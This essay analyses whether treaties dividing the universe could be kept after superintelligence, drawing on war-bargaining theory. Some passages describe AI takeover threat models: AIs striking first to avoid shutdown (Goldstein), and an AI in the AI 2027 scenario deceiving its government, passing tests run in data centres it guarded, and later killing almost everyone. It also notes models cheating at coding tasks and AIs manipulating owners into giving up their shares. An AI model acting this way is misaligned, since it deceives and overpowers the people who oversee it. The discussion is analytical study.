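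Greenblatt's way of counting deaths suggests a stricter rule. He counts uploading a person as a death unless they agree to it or would accept it on reflection. He also counts it as a death to change someone, without informed consent, into a person with wildly different preferences. But he doesn't call it extinction if people knowingly choose to become something very unlike today's humans. A treaty could likewise give humanity's share to the people alive when it was signed, their descendants, and whatever any of them freely chose to become. People who chose to be enhanced would keep their share, but substitutes made by the AI would get none.

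Copies of people are harder to fit into this scheme. Shulman and Bostrom defend the principle that two minds with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. A copy would then matter as much as the original. But it need not get a new share, because the law could make people divide their own votes and property with their copies. Someone with 25 million stars who made a billion copies of themselves could give each of them a fortieth of a star, which would still provide hundreds of billions of times as much energy as all of humanity uses now.

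Counting only unenhanced people would be simpler, but it would penalize anyone who enhanced themselves to keep up with the AI systems around them. Humanity's share would then belong to some of the least capable and most easily fooled minds in existence.

### Signing it away

An AI could respect every contract and still end up with everything by persuading people to give it their shares. A reader of *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* noted that respecting property rights is harder than it sounds when one side is far more capable than the other. A superintelligence might offer someone a wonderful century in return for 25 million stars, and the owner might happily sign without understanding what they were giving up.

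Even a small yearly risk that an owner will be talked out of a share matters, because the guarantee has to last so long. If the risk is one in a million each year, the owner has a 37% chance of still having the share after a million years, and practically no chance after a billion. For an even chance of keeping it for 10 billion years, the yearly risk would have to be below one in 14 billion.

Making the share inalienable would block the sale. Bostrom and colleagues favour some guaranteed power or inalienable rights for individuals, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives. But an owner who can't sell a galaxy can still be persuaded to use it exactly as the AI wishes. If enough owners were persuaded, they could also vote to repeal the ban on sales.

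Banning all persuasion would go too far, since people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A treaty could instead give every owner an AI adviser that is as capable as the persuader and has nothing to gain from the transfer. The treaty would allow a transfer only if the adviser agreed that the owner understood it. People would need at least one superintelligence they could trust to care about their interests.

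A subsistence floor is harder to lose than a percentage of the universe's resources. Someone who owns 25 million stars can sign them all away at once. But if people receive food and energy every day and can't pledge future deliveries, someone who gives away today's still gets tomorrow's. Anyone trying to talk people out of their deliveries would have to succeed again and again, and would gain very little each time.

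## Why a promise made during growth can fail afterwards

A strong party that can't persuade a weak one to give up its share may still be able to take it by force. Suppose North and South sign their treaty as equals, and a few centuries later North could defeat South at almost no risk. North could then either honour the treaty or take all the resources. If South can see this coming, the treaty may fail before North breaks it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because some party will later gain by breaking it and the others know this.

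### Why rational enemies fight

Most of the theory comes from political scientists who study the causes of war. War destroys things that both sides want, so enemies who agree on its likely outcome could do better by accepting that outcome without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stops them from doing so.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) states the puzzle mathematically. Suppose one side would win everything with probability p, and war would destroy a fraction d of the total. That side can expect p(1 − d) from a war, and its enemy can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so peace leaves an extra d to share. Both sides prefer peace if the first side gets a share between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.1, this is the range of 72% to 82% in the earlier example of North and South.

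Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might fight anyway. One is that each side has military secrets and a motive to bluff, so they misjudge each other. The other is that they can't trust each other to keep the bargain, even if they have no secrets. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can safely turn around. The threat of revenge keeps many repeated dealings honest, but it doesn't protect a gunslinger who would be dead before he could retaliate. A conquered civilisation may be equally unable to retaliate.

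Fearon also thought that some disputes might cause war because nobody can divide the thing in dispute, though he found this explanation less persuasive. Powell replies that the two sides, such as two religions claiming a holy site, could always draw lots, with the same odds as a war and none of the damage. But the loser would have no reason to hand over what was in dispute, so this is a commitment problem too.

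Promises are hardest to trust when one side is getting stronger. Some German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 because Russia's army was growing. Russia might have wanted to promise not to use its future strength against Austria's interests in the Balkans, but nobody would have believed it. Fearon doubts that fear of Russia's growing power caused the war by itself, but he thinks it made Berlin more willing to take the risk. In his account, the declining side in such a case attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, whether or not it expects its rival to attack.

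### How large a shift is too large

Powell derived a condition for when this happens. In each period, two parties divide a pie of size 1. They value a pie in the next period at δ times a pie now, where δ is a little less than 1, so all present and future pies together are worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what parties 1 and 2 could each secure by fighting at time t.

Party 1 is about to become stronger. To prevent an attack now, it has to offer party 2 at least M₂(t). It can hand over the whole of today's pie and promise part of the later ones. But from the next period on, it can get M₁(t+1) by fighting, so nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less. The most it can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)]. If that is less than M₂(t), party 2 fights. Rearranged, the condition for war is

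δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Peaceful bargaining breaks down when the amount party 1 can secure by force grows in one period by more than the gains from peace. Those gains are what remains of the total after subtracting what each party could get by fighting.

The condition becomes simpler if the parties are very patient and the rising side's chance of victory goes up once, by Δ. The declining side then attacks if Δ(1 − d) > d, where d is the share of everything that war would destroy. If war would destroy 1%, a shift of just over one percentage point is enough. The shift has to exceed about 11 points if war would destroy 10%, and about 43 points if it would destroy 30%. If war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

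Whether the damage is permanent also matters. Fearon's model treats the damage from war as a single loss, while Powell's takes the same fraction out of what is left to divide in every later period. To a party that cares about the next 10 billion years, a single loss is close to nothing, so under Fearon's assumption almost any expected decline would justify an attack. Wrecked factories and cities would fit that assumption if the winner could rebuild them within a few centuries, but stars burned to power the fighting would be lost permanently.

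### A deal that holds while there is growth

A simple model shows how the end of growth can undo a treaty. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. North is the stronger party and holds a share s. It would win a fight with probability p, fighting destroys a fraction d, and twice as much is always twice as good. North keeps the deal if

s ≥ p(1 − d),

so South can hold at most 1 − p(1 − d). If p is 0.99 and d is 0.1, North can expect 89.1% from a war, and South can safely hold no more than 10.9%. Only one percentage point of that comes from the chance that North would lose. The rest comes from the damage.

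Now suppose the economy is still growing and a war would end the growth. If the future without growth is worth a tenth as much as the peaceful one, North can expect a tenth of 89.1%, or 8.9%, from attacking. South can then hold up to about 91%. When growth stops, North no longer gives up any growth by attacking, and South's limit falls back to 10.9%.

| How much peace would still multiply the total | Most that South can hold |
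|---|---|
| 10 times | 91% |
| 4 times | 78% |
| 2 times | 55% |
| 1.25 times | 29% |
| No further growth | 11% |

An even split would fail before growth ended, once continued peace would raise the total by less than 78%. North would not have to become stronger for this to happen. It may have had a 99% chance of victory for centuries and kept the treaty only because it would have lost more from a war than South's half was worth.

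Growth protects South only if a war would stop that growth. If North could conquer South and then keep growing alone, the gains from war would grow as fast as the gains from peace, and the limit would be 10.9% throughout. Today's economies depend on trade, specialists and investors who expect to keep their profits, so conquest usually harms growth a lot. A superintelligence that did its own research and built its own factories might lose much less by fighting.

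*Liberalism Forever* (2026) is optimistic about property rights in general because of how the Industrial Revolution turned out. Marx predicted a crisis, but wages rose and political power spread more widely, and the paper credits liberal institutions with this. It also credits property rights and freedom of contract with making industrial growth possible. But if governments have respected these rights partly because seizing everything would have stopped growth, they will have one less reason to respect them at technological maturity, when growth has ended anyway.

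Diminishing returns hardly help South at this stage. If North values resources at the square root of their amount, the limit rises only from 10.9% to 11.8%, because a party with a 99% chance of winning has almost no risk to insure against.

Small promises are much safer than equal splits. Even if North is certain to win a war, it will keep any promise no larger than the fraction the war would destroy. The United States and China, for example, might promise each other 20% before the race to superintelligence. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, the winner of the race will keep that promise only while its chance of winning the war is below 89%. If the war would destroy a fifth or more, it will keep the promise however strong it becomes.

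An AI that cared nothing for people would still honour a guarantee of 0.01% of the universe for humanity if it expected to lose at least that share of what it could own by fighting them, either through defeat or through resources lost in the fighting. But a superintelligence might have only a one-in-a-million chance of defeat and expect to lose only a millionth of its resources in the fighting. It would then have reason to leave humanity at most about two millionths of the universe, or 40,000 galaxies, which is far less than the 2 million that the guarantee promises.

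### Attacking before it is too late

South can make the same calculation. In the next example, growth still depends on peace, but South's chance of winning a war falls as the total rises. The winner keeps nine tenths of what exists at the time, and nothing grows afterwards.

| Stage | Resources, compared with the final total | South's chance of winning | What South can expect from a war, as a share of the final total |
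|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Middle | 50% | 30% | 13.5% |
| Late | 90% | 10% | 8.1% |
| End | 100% | 1% | 0.9% |

If South waits until growth ends, it can count on at most 10.9% of what the two sides would have had under peace, since North would take back anything above that. At the start, South does better to wait, because it would lose nearly all the growth in a war. In the middle, it expects 13.5% from a war and at most 10.9% from peace, so it attacks. North can expect 31.5% from this war. Together they get 45% of the peacetime total, so the war wastes 55% of it while South gains less than three percentage points.

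North would gladly promise South 20% to prevent this, but South knows that North won't keep the promise once growth ends. Paying in advance hardly helps, because even everything both powers produce in a century would be tiny compared with billions of years of later income.

South might also try to hold North back without a war, and a leading power might do the same to rivals before they catch up. A Forethought podcast discusses whether the United States could "pull up the ladder" by using its lead in rocketry to keep other countries out of space. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, the United States could have about 99% of the world's launch capacity.

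Restricting a rival's growth can itself start a war. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state should keep the peace, because it will be stronger later. Yet Germany and Japan entered the Second World War while they were weaker than their enemies and still rising. Japan attacked the United States a few months after the Americans cut off its oil. A rising country has much less reason to wait if it expects others to stop its growth.

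The rising side could restrain itself instead. Fearon notes that it may want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack, and that European states that gained territory were once expected to let their rivals gain some too. Chadefaux (2011) shows in *Bargaining over power* that, in a model where all parties have all the relevant information, shifts in power never cause war as long as the parties can negotiate over the sources of power. States do this when they agree on demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes.

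For North and South, this would mean a treaty about AI and weapons as well as galaxies. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, North would have to keep its chance of victory at or below 55.6% for an even split to stay safe after growth ends. South would also need to see what North was building. A power that could secretly copy its best AI systems would find it hard to prove that it had stopped.

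Some concessions make the problem worse because they themselves shift power. In 1939, the Soviet Union asked Finland for some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. According to Fearon, the Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to demand more, and the Winter War followed. In a later model, which Powell builds on, Fearon showed that a series of small concessions need not lead to war if each shifts the balance only slightly. The danger comes from conceding places like a mountain pass, where a little territory makes a large military difference.

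Distant galaxies are unusually safe to bargain over in this respect. If South gives up a galaxy 5 billion light years away, North gains no strength from it for at least 5 billion years. The Sun is more like the mountain pass, since whoever controls its energy could probably dominate everyone else in the solar system. A treaty that divided the galaxies fairly but gave one party the Sun would also give that party the means to break the treaty.

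### Nobody above the winner

Companies often sign long contracts with rivals because a court can enforce them. The economist Daron Acemoglu explains in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003) why such contracts don't work for whoever controls the state. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people who can bargain freely and cheaply will reach an efficient result whoever starts with the legal rights. If the same were true of politics, a society would always choose the policies that made it richest and then divide the gains between the powerful and everyone else.

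Acemoglu objects that the powerful can't make binding promises, because no outside agency can force them to keep their word. Suppose a dictator's rule makes a country poor. The citizens could offer the dictator a generous pension in return for free elections, but they may stop paying once the dictator steps down. If the dictator instead stays in office and promises to stop seizing property, the citizens can't enforce the promise. Both deals fail, even though each would benefit both sides.

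*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment that supports the theory. Groups generally did better when the rules gave players more ways to commit themselves, even when only some players could do so and even when using these options meant redistributing political power. The eventual winner of the race to superintelligence might therefore sincerely want to bind itself beforehand, because others would give it more in return. But players in an experiment can rely on the experimenters to enforce the rules. If North can defeat every court, army and rival, it can also break any rule it agreed to.

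### When humanity is the declining side

Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans and whose power is roughly equal to humanity's. The paper leaves out AI that is vastly stronger, for the same reason that people who step on anthills don't bargain with ants. (It gives the upper end of the range of acceptable bargains as (1 − p)(1 − d), which is what the other side expects from war. The correct figure is 1 minus that amount.)

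In Goldstein's version, humanity is the declining power. AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they may speed this up by improving themselves. People therefore have a reason to shut them down or restrict them early. The systems may foresee this and attack first, even though they would otherwise do better to wait. Sudden jumps are the most dangerous because rivals can adjust a bargain to gradual changes but may not have time when the change is abrupt.

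The two most obvious compromises would themselves shift power, which makes them more like the Finnish islands than like distant galaxies. Letting an AI improve itself a little would make it a stronger opponent in the next negotiation, and an AI that accepted an off-switch would lose most of its ability to resist people's later demands.

The two sides may also disagree about who would win a war. Tests of AI systems consist largely of questions and tasks, and nobody knows how to convert a test score into a chance of victory. There has also never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Goldstein adds that many people may assume AI will always be docile, and so put their chance of winning at 100%.

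Wars between countries often stop at a conspicuous line that each side expects the other to respect, such as a river, a coast or the ban on nuclear weapons. Goldstein fears that a war with AI systems would have few such lines, because the systems may have no territory, cities or civilians. One suggestion in the paper is to give them a state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that its border could serve as such a line. Similarly, a treaty that gives each party one side of a plane through the Milky Way may be easier to keep than one that promises each party 50%, because a craft on the wrong side of the plane is an obvious violation, while a party that takes 51% can attribute the excess to an accounting error.

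Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that today's law makes conflict between humans and AI systems more likely. They describe a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides would prefer peace, but each does best by disempowering or destroying the other, whatever its rival does. They propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and go to court, as companies can. Both sides could then gain more by trading than by fighting.

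Trade of this kind discourages war, as growth does in the model above, because a war would end it. It would protect people for as long as they had something to sell. Once AI systems could do everything better and more cheaply themselves, they would lose little trade by going to war, just as North would lose no growth by going to war at technological maturity. Salib and Goldstein's proposal may therefore be most useful in the years before superintelligence, when each side still needs the other.

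Goldstein also proposes limiting how fast AI improves, particularly by stopping AI systems from improving other AI systems. This fits Powell's condition, since slower improvement means a smaller shift in power in each period. But the limit would delay the growth that makes sharing easy. A limit that only slowed the change would give people more time to agree on a bargain and find ways to enforce it, but they would still end up as the weaker side.

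### Does maturity freeze power?

The shift in power that leads the stronger side to break its promise may come before growth ends, although the usual account places it afterwards. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* notes that new technologies have often upset existing powers, and that this cause of disruption would disappear as civilisation approached technological maturity. Nobody could then pull ahead by inventing a better weapon. If every party's chance of victory stayed the same, Powell's condition would never hold, and no party would have reason to attack early to avoid fighting from a weaker position later.

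Disagreements about who would win might also become rarer. Once both sides know every useful technology, each can work out what the other could build with the matter and energy it has. They may still hide where their forces are, but neither has to fear a secret breakthrough.

The largest shifts in power therefore probably come before maturity, when a lead of a few months in AI research could decide the outcome. A treaty signed today would have to survive those shifts. Waiting until maturity to sign would avoid them, but by then the winner might have no reason to agree.

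A freeze would also preserve whatever balance of power existed when it began. If South reaches maturity with a 50% chance of winning a war, and a war would destroy a tenth of the universe's resources, it can keep half of them indefinitely. With a 1% chance, it can keep only 10.9%, and no later invention will help it recover. It would hold more only if North chose to let it, though that arrangement could also last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* distinguishes a state that nobody can leave from one that lasts because the people in power keep choosing it.

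Power could still shift without new inventions. *AGI and Lock-in* lists four things that have made institutions unstable: foreign intervention, ageing and death, technological or social change, and internal rebellion. Maturity would end technological change, and rulers might stop ageing or hand over power to AI systems that don't age. But a rebellion could split North, or a third power could change sides. An alien civilisation could also arrive on South's border and leave South with much less matter to defend itself.

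Expansion could also change the balance of power if North had better access to unclaimed galaxies for billions of years and slowly became stronger. The change in any one century would be tiny, but *Commitment and conflict* finds that relatively slow, persistent shifts can also lead to preventive war. Suppose that North's chance of winning rises from 50% to 65% over 15 billion years, that a war would destroy a tenth of all resources, and that both powers care equally about each of the next trillion years. South expects 45% of the resources from fighting now. Even if North gave South everything for the first 15 billion years, it could credibly promise only 41.5% after that, for an average of about 42%, so South would do better to attack at once.

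War is possible even if the balance of power never shifts, because two equal powers can't both feel safe if attacking first is a large enough advantage. Suppose that a war destroys a tenth of everything and that whoever strikes first has a 60% chance of winning what remains. Each side can then expect 54% of the original total by attacking first, and no treaty can give both sides that much.

Defence spending can have the same effect. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, when the Soviet Union did not yet have a large nuclear force. Eisenhower feared that the expense of deterring the Soviets indefinitely would drive the United States to either war or dictatorship. He wondered whether duty to future generations might require starting a war "at the most propitious moment that we could designate". In Powell's model, at least one of two patient powers prefers war whenever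 fighting would destroy less than they spend together on defence. If North and South together had to spend 5% of their resources on guarding their borders forever, at least one of them would prefer a war that destroyed 3% and left a single owner.

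## What could enforce a division

North will keep its treaty with South only while its own share is at least p(1 − d), where p is its chance of winning a war and d is the fraction of all resources that the war would destroy. South can keep a larger share only if something lowers North's chance of winning, increases the losses from fighting, or changes what North wants. Some writers expect the distance between galaxies to be enough to enforce the division. Others would build an AI to enforce it, or hope that AI systems will have their own reasons to respect the law.

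### Distance as a defence

Defence dominance means that holding territory takes far fewer resources than conquering it. If galaxies are easy to defend, North's chance of taking one from South will stay low even when North is far richer.

Sending an army across such distances certainly takes a lot of resources. Suppose North launches its invaders with perfect efficiency, and they brake with engines that turn fuel entirely into light. For every kilogram that arrives, North has to start with 1/(1 − v) kilograms of matter, where v is the speed of travel as a fraction of the speed of light. A slower attack uses less matter but gives South more warning, because light from the launch arrives further ahead of the invaders. The table assumes a target 10 million light years away.

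| Speed of the attack | Matter used for each kilogram that arrives | Warning, if South sees the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 2 kg | 10 million years |
| 80% of light speed | 5 kg | 2.5 million years |
| 99% of light speed | 100 kg | 100,000 years |

Suppose North has ten times South's forces, and its chance of winning equals its share of the forces that reach the battle. At close range, where all of North's forces arrive, that chance is 10/11, or 91%. If North attacks at 80% of light speed, only a fifth of its forces arrive, and the chance drops to 2/3. If a war would destroy a tenth of everything, this drop raises the largest share South can safely hold from 18% to 40%.

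But South's galaxies are too far apart to help one another. If North attacks them one at a time, it might send a thousand times the forces of each defender. Even if North lost four fifths of those forces on the way, it would still outnumber each defender 200 to 1.

Defenders may have other advantages, but nobody knows what weapons or fortifications a mature civilisation could build. In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is surprised at how confidently people say that space warfare favours the defender. One commenter on the talk put the chance that it does at about 80%.

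Even if the commenter is right, defence dominance protects whoever is already in a galaxy, who may not be its owner under the treaty. South won't reach most of its galaxies for billions of years. If North gets to one of them first, South has to attack to recover it, and North has the defender's advantage.

South could threaten to punish North afterwards, but Forethought thinks this is hopeless over millions of light years. If North seizes a galaxy 2 million light years from South's nearest fleet, South learns of it 2 million years later, and the fleet needs at least another 2 million years to arrive. The delay alone need not ruin the threat. If North cares equally about each of the next trillion years, 4 million years of using the galaxy is only 0.0004% of the total, and certain punishment would easily outweigh it. But North would also have those 4 million years to fortify the galaxy. South's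 neighbours would probably stay out of the war too, since each would rather strengthen its own defences and let others do the fighting.

Contracts between galaxies have a similar problem. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth fills some of his computers with hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy runs simulated copies of Earl. From space, computers running hedonium may look the same as computers running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats and Earl finds out 2 million years later, Earl can stop running hedonium, but Andy has already had 2 million years of it without doing his part.

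Strong defences would also let the people who control a star system create suffering there on a vast scale, because nobody outside could stop them. They could also destroy their neighbours without conquering them, if vacuum decay is physically possible. In vacuum decay, empty space collapses into a more stable state, and the collapse spreads at the speed of light, destroying all matter in its path. The victims would have no warning, and no one would be left to punish whoever started it.

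### A guard in every colony

Forethought therefore proposed in August 2026 that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligence, called a nightwatchman, so that the enforcer would be where a violation would happen. The proposal develops a remark in the space plan of *AI 2040*. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people, property and contracts.

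The nightwatchmen would enforce a short code that protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Within those limits, colonists could govern themselves as they liked. A new probe could leave the colony only if it carried a copy of the nightwatchman and obeyed any rules against wasteful racing. People in different galaxies could also ask the nightwatchmen to enforce their contracts. The nightwatchman in Andromeda, for example, would check what a party there was running and stop them from cheating. The nightwatchmen might also collect taxes.

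All this works only if the nightwatchman can always defeat everyone else in its star system. It arrives with the first machines, so it starts out in control. To stay in control, it watches large factories, audits how people use their computers, and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it. North would then have almost no chance of seizing South's galaxies, because any fleet it built would first have to get past the nightwatchman in the fleet's home system.

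Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be 100% reliable, since even rare failures would be certain to happen somewhere among so many stars. If there are 2 × 10²¹ star systems and one nightwatchman in a trillion fails, 2 billion systems would be unguarded. This would hardly matter for theft, because those systems are a trillionth of the total and the others could defend themselves, but a single failure could be enough to allow vacuum decay. Forethought accepts that the code could set different standards for different crimes, such as loose checks on tax evasion and extremely strict ones on anything that might destroy the universe.

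Identical nightwatchmen would also share any flaw. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal bug. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that all the nightwatchmen fail. If the colonies use 100 independent designs, the chance that all of them fail is practically zero, but there is a 63% chance that at least one fails. So variety is better against theft, which harms a few colonies at a time, and a single design is better against vacuum decay, where one failure destroys everyone.

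Another danger is lock-in, because a code that is too broad and too hard to change could stop moral progress forever. But someone will find a way round a code that is too narrow, or rewrite one that is too easy to change. Forethought suggests that legitimate authorities should be able to send updates, for example after a vote or when somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. An update would take more than 5 billion years to reach a colony 5 billion light years away, which would follow the old rules until then. Whoever controlled the updates would also control every nightwatchman. If North captured the voting process, it could order them all to enforce a new division at South's expense.

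Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without a guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. It trusts no present government with such power, because tools for catching terrorists also catch dissidents. It hopes that backups, error correction and mathematical proofs about software will eventually provide the guarantee. But such a proof needs an exact definition of each crime, and *AI 2040* predicts that slavery and torture will be hard to define.

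The nightwatchmen might not have to last forever. Once galaxies have drifted so far apart that nothing can travel between them, no one can seize another galaxy, and a disaster in one can't spread to the rest. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could then switch themselves off. If most lives come after that point, only a small fraction of people would ever live under surveillance. But people within each galaxy could still rob one another, and nobody would be watching for torture.

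Putting nightwatchmen aboard every probe may be harder than designing them. Someone has to control every launch from the solar system, which is hard when a self-copying probe might weigh only 30 grams. One secret launch could found a line of colonies with no nightwatchmen, and if defence is easy, the others could never remove it. Forethought also suggests waiting until near technological maturity, when people will know which dangers to guard against. Waiting would put only a tiny share of galaxies out of reach, but by then North may be strong enough to refuse an impartial guard, or to insist on one that serves North.

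### An AI that both sides build

North and South could avoid that problem by building the enforcer while each still has bargaining power. *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario from the forecasters behind *AI 2040*, describes how this might work. In both of its endings, a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces a treaty between the United States and China.

In the ending where humans keep control of the American AI, the Chinese AI secretly contacts the American one. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants resources for its own research. The two systems divide space roughly according to power, so the American side gets property rights to most of it and the Chinese AI gets the rest. The Chinese AI would also let the Americans overthrow China's government in return for an extra few percent.

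Neither AI trusts the other, so they design Consensus-1 together. Its overriding goal is to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. The two AIs also design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries gradually replace their old chips with the new ones. China's leaders see only a public peace treaty, which relies on the same AI and chips and gives both countries nearly everything they want.

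Cheating becomes more dangerous as more of the chips are replaced. In the scenario's example, if one side breaks the deal when 30% of the chips are new, it has to fight that 30% of its own machines as well as everything its rival has. If the two sides began with 100 units of force each, the cheater would have 70 against 130. By the same rule as before, its chance of winning would be 35% instead of 50%.

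A much stronger power could bind itself in the same way. If North has ten times South's forces and a war would destroy a tenth of everything, an even split becomes safe once North has converted about 39% of its machines. This would answer Acemoglu's objection that nobody can hold the powerful to their promises, because the enforcer would run on North's own hardware. But North has to give up its advantage voluntarily, and it can stop at any point before 39%.

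Each side has to check that Consensus-1 really wants what the treaty says and that the new chips can't run any other AI. Both countries must replace their chips at about the same pace, starting with the most important ones, so that neither gets a chance to cheat. Hidden data centres are also a risk, although they become less dangerous over time because each country's converted machines will search for them. *AI 2027* concedes that building an AI to follow a treaty is impossible today. It expects this to become easy once people can reliably give a superintelligence any goals at all, but expects checking the chip replacement to remain tricky.

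People also have to know whom their own AI is working for, and in both endings some people get this wrong. In one ending, China's leaders trust their AI, which has already betrayed them, and in 2030 it helps to overthrow them. American diplomats had warned them and offered a set of tests, but the Chinese ran the tests in data centres that the AI was guarding, and it passed. In the other ending, neither country's AI is loyal to humans. Consensus-1 is supposed to help both nations flourish, but it inherits the goals of the two systems that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

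*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario written with help from the same forecasters, shows how painful the wait for the new chips could be. Making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies hope that no more than 5% of the total is hidden. Once tamper-resistant devices let inspectors confirm that nobody is training new AI, countries lift the limits on cables and gradually reopen their data centres. Even at the end, the AIs are only fairly certain that Consensus-1 will honour their deal.

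The terms of that deal are also worrying, because a perfect enforcer would make the results of a threat permanent. Two AIs with alien goals get 75% of space between them, even though they think they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world. They get this much because they have biological weapons and are willing to use them, while the AI that represents humanity hates the thought of mass death and would rather accept a small share than risk everything.

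These are stories, and *AI 2027* describes itself as a forecast, not a recommendation. They show that the method is coherent if people can control what a superintelligence wants. But people with that control could also build a loyal negotiator, and if they couldn't build one, they couldn't trust Consensus-1 either.

### Why AIs might want property law

AI systems might protect human property without any special enforcer if they did better under a system of law than without one. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs economic rights, described earlier, would make fighting less attractive, because a war would end a long series of small, profitable trades. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs only a right not to suffer needless harm, like the one many animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

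Salib defends the idea against the objection that AIs will soon do everything better than people. In his example, an AI that wants to find prime numbers has a limited supply of chips. It could use one to run a robot that looks after its servers better than a person would, but then it couldn't use that chip to find primes. The AI therefore prefers to pay people for this work, perhaps with a vaccine that takes it almost no effort to design.

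Whether this lasts depends on what another chip costs. Suppose a chip finds primes worth 1,000 to the AI. If the AI can't get any more chips, it will pay a person up to 1,000 to take over a chip's maintenance work. If it can make another chip for 10, it will pay a person at most 10, and someone whose food and housing cost 20 can't live on that wage. A reader raised this objection, noting that employers can't manufacture workers today but could manufacture AIs. Salib agreed that there were no guarantees, though he expected profitable trade to last much longer than people usually assume.

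Guive Assadi, chief of staff at the AI company Mechanize, makes a case for AI property rights that doesn't depend on human workers. In AXRP's *48* (2026), an AI safety podcast interview, Assadi points out that the other 49 American states could take everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They have enough votes to change the constitution and could easily win a war. Assadi argues that they don't because everyone would then fear being next, and would work and invest less. After the Bolsheviks seized nearly all land and factories in Russia, industrial output fell by 80%.

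The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that humans would not be in the position of the Alaskans. If people produced nothing, robbing them would not discourage any useful work, and AIs that were still productive would have no reason to think they would be robbed next. Assadi replied that these AIs would become obsolete too. If there were three generations of AI with different abilities, all more capable than people, and the newest took human property because humans were useless, the oldest could see that the same would happen to it once it became useless.

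A fairly small added risk of losing everything would be enough to deter the oldest generation from helping to take humans' share. If the oldest generation owns 30% of everything, humans own 10%, and three generations split the humans' share equally, the oldest would end up with 33.3%. That is a bad deal if it raises the oldest generation's risk of losing everything by more than ten percentage points. If humans own only 0.01%, an extra risk of about 1 in 9,000 is enough to make it a bad deal.

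Filan noticed that the argument relies on continued progress in AI, which is a serious weakness for a promise that has to last for billions of years. At technological maturity, no better AI is coming, so the existing systems have no reason to fear becoming obsolete and can treat humans as a special case. Assadi suggests that AIs might also want to retire and live off their savings, but his argument doesn't depend on this, and Filan doubts that anyone would build an AI that wanted to.

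AIs might also keep upgrading themselves and never become obsolete. Assadi asks why humans could not do the same. AXRP's host thinks an AI would be much easier to upgrade, because engineers can record everything it learned from and inspect all of its artificial neurons.

### Does property rest on force?

*Dos Capital* reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky complained of a "huge, bizarre, and unflagged presumption" that property rights would survive superintelligence. A 2026 essay against the idea of owning galaxies develops this complaint by describing property rights as entries in government databases, which matter only because somebody with enough power enforces them. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. According to the essay, several AIs might respect one another's property because war is expensive, but there is no apparent reason for them to include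 humans.

Scott Alexander agreed that property rights might not survive, and had already written in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that AI might make ordinary property relations meaningless. But he thought their survival was a possibility worth considering. AI companies already train their models to follow written rules, such as serving users well and obeying the law. Alexander guessed that these rules would stay much the same until AI could do the work of a good remote employee, and that there would be little time to change them between then and superintelligence. If so, existing laws and money would continue because nobody had taken the time to replace them.

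On this view, property rights would be enforced by an AI whose goals include obeying the law. A company head who wanted the AI to serve him personally would have to write that loyalty into a public document or get the staff who train the model to join a conspiracy. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get staff to poison 1% of the patients.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that current models cheat at programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed the rules they were trained on. Another thought a leader could prepare a takeover in steps that each looked harmless, such as keeping the right to update the rules and using it at the last moment. A third noted that the whole company might turn on the rest of the world, which would require no conspiracy within the company. Alexander had pointed to the ending of *AI 2027* in which humans keep control. In that ending,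 a small committee of officials and executives commands the AIs, and one reader thought the committee looked like a new ruling class that had replaced the shareholders. Alexander replied that a company head could not seize power without the government and business leaders who sit on that committee, and that such a group might plausibly keep money for some of the same reasons people in power keep it now.

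Another reader took an answer from John Maynard Smith's work in biology. Animals often defend what they hold and retreat from what others hold. Suppose two equally strong animals want something worth V, and the loser of a fight suffers an injury worth −C. If both follow this rule, each gets V/2 on average, because each is the owner half the time. Against an animal that follows the rule, one that always fights gets V when it is the owner and an average of (V − C)/2 when it isn't, which averages V/2 + (V − C)/4. This is less than V/2 if C is greater than V, so respect for ownership can survive without a law to enforce it.

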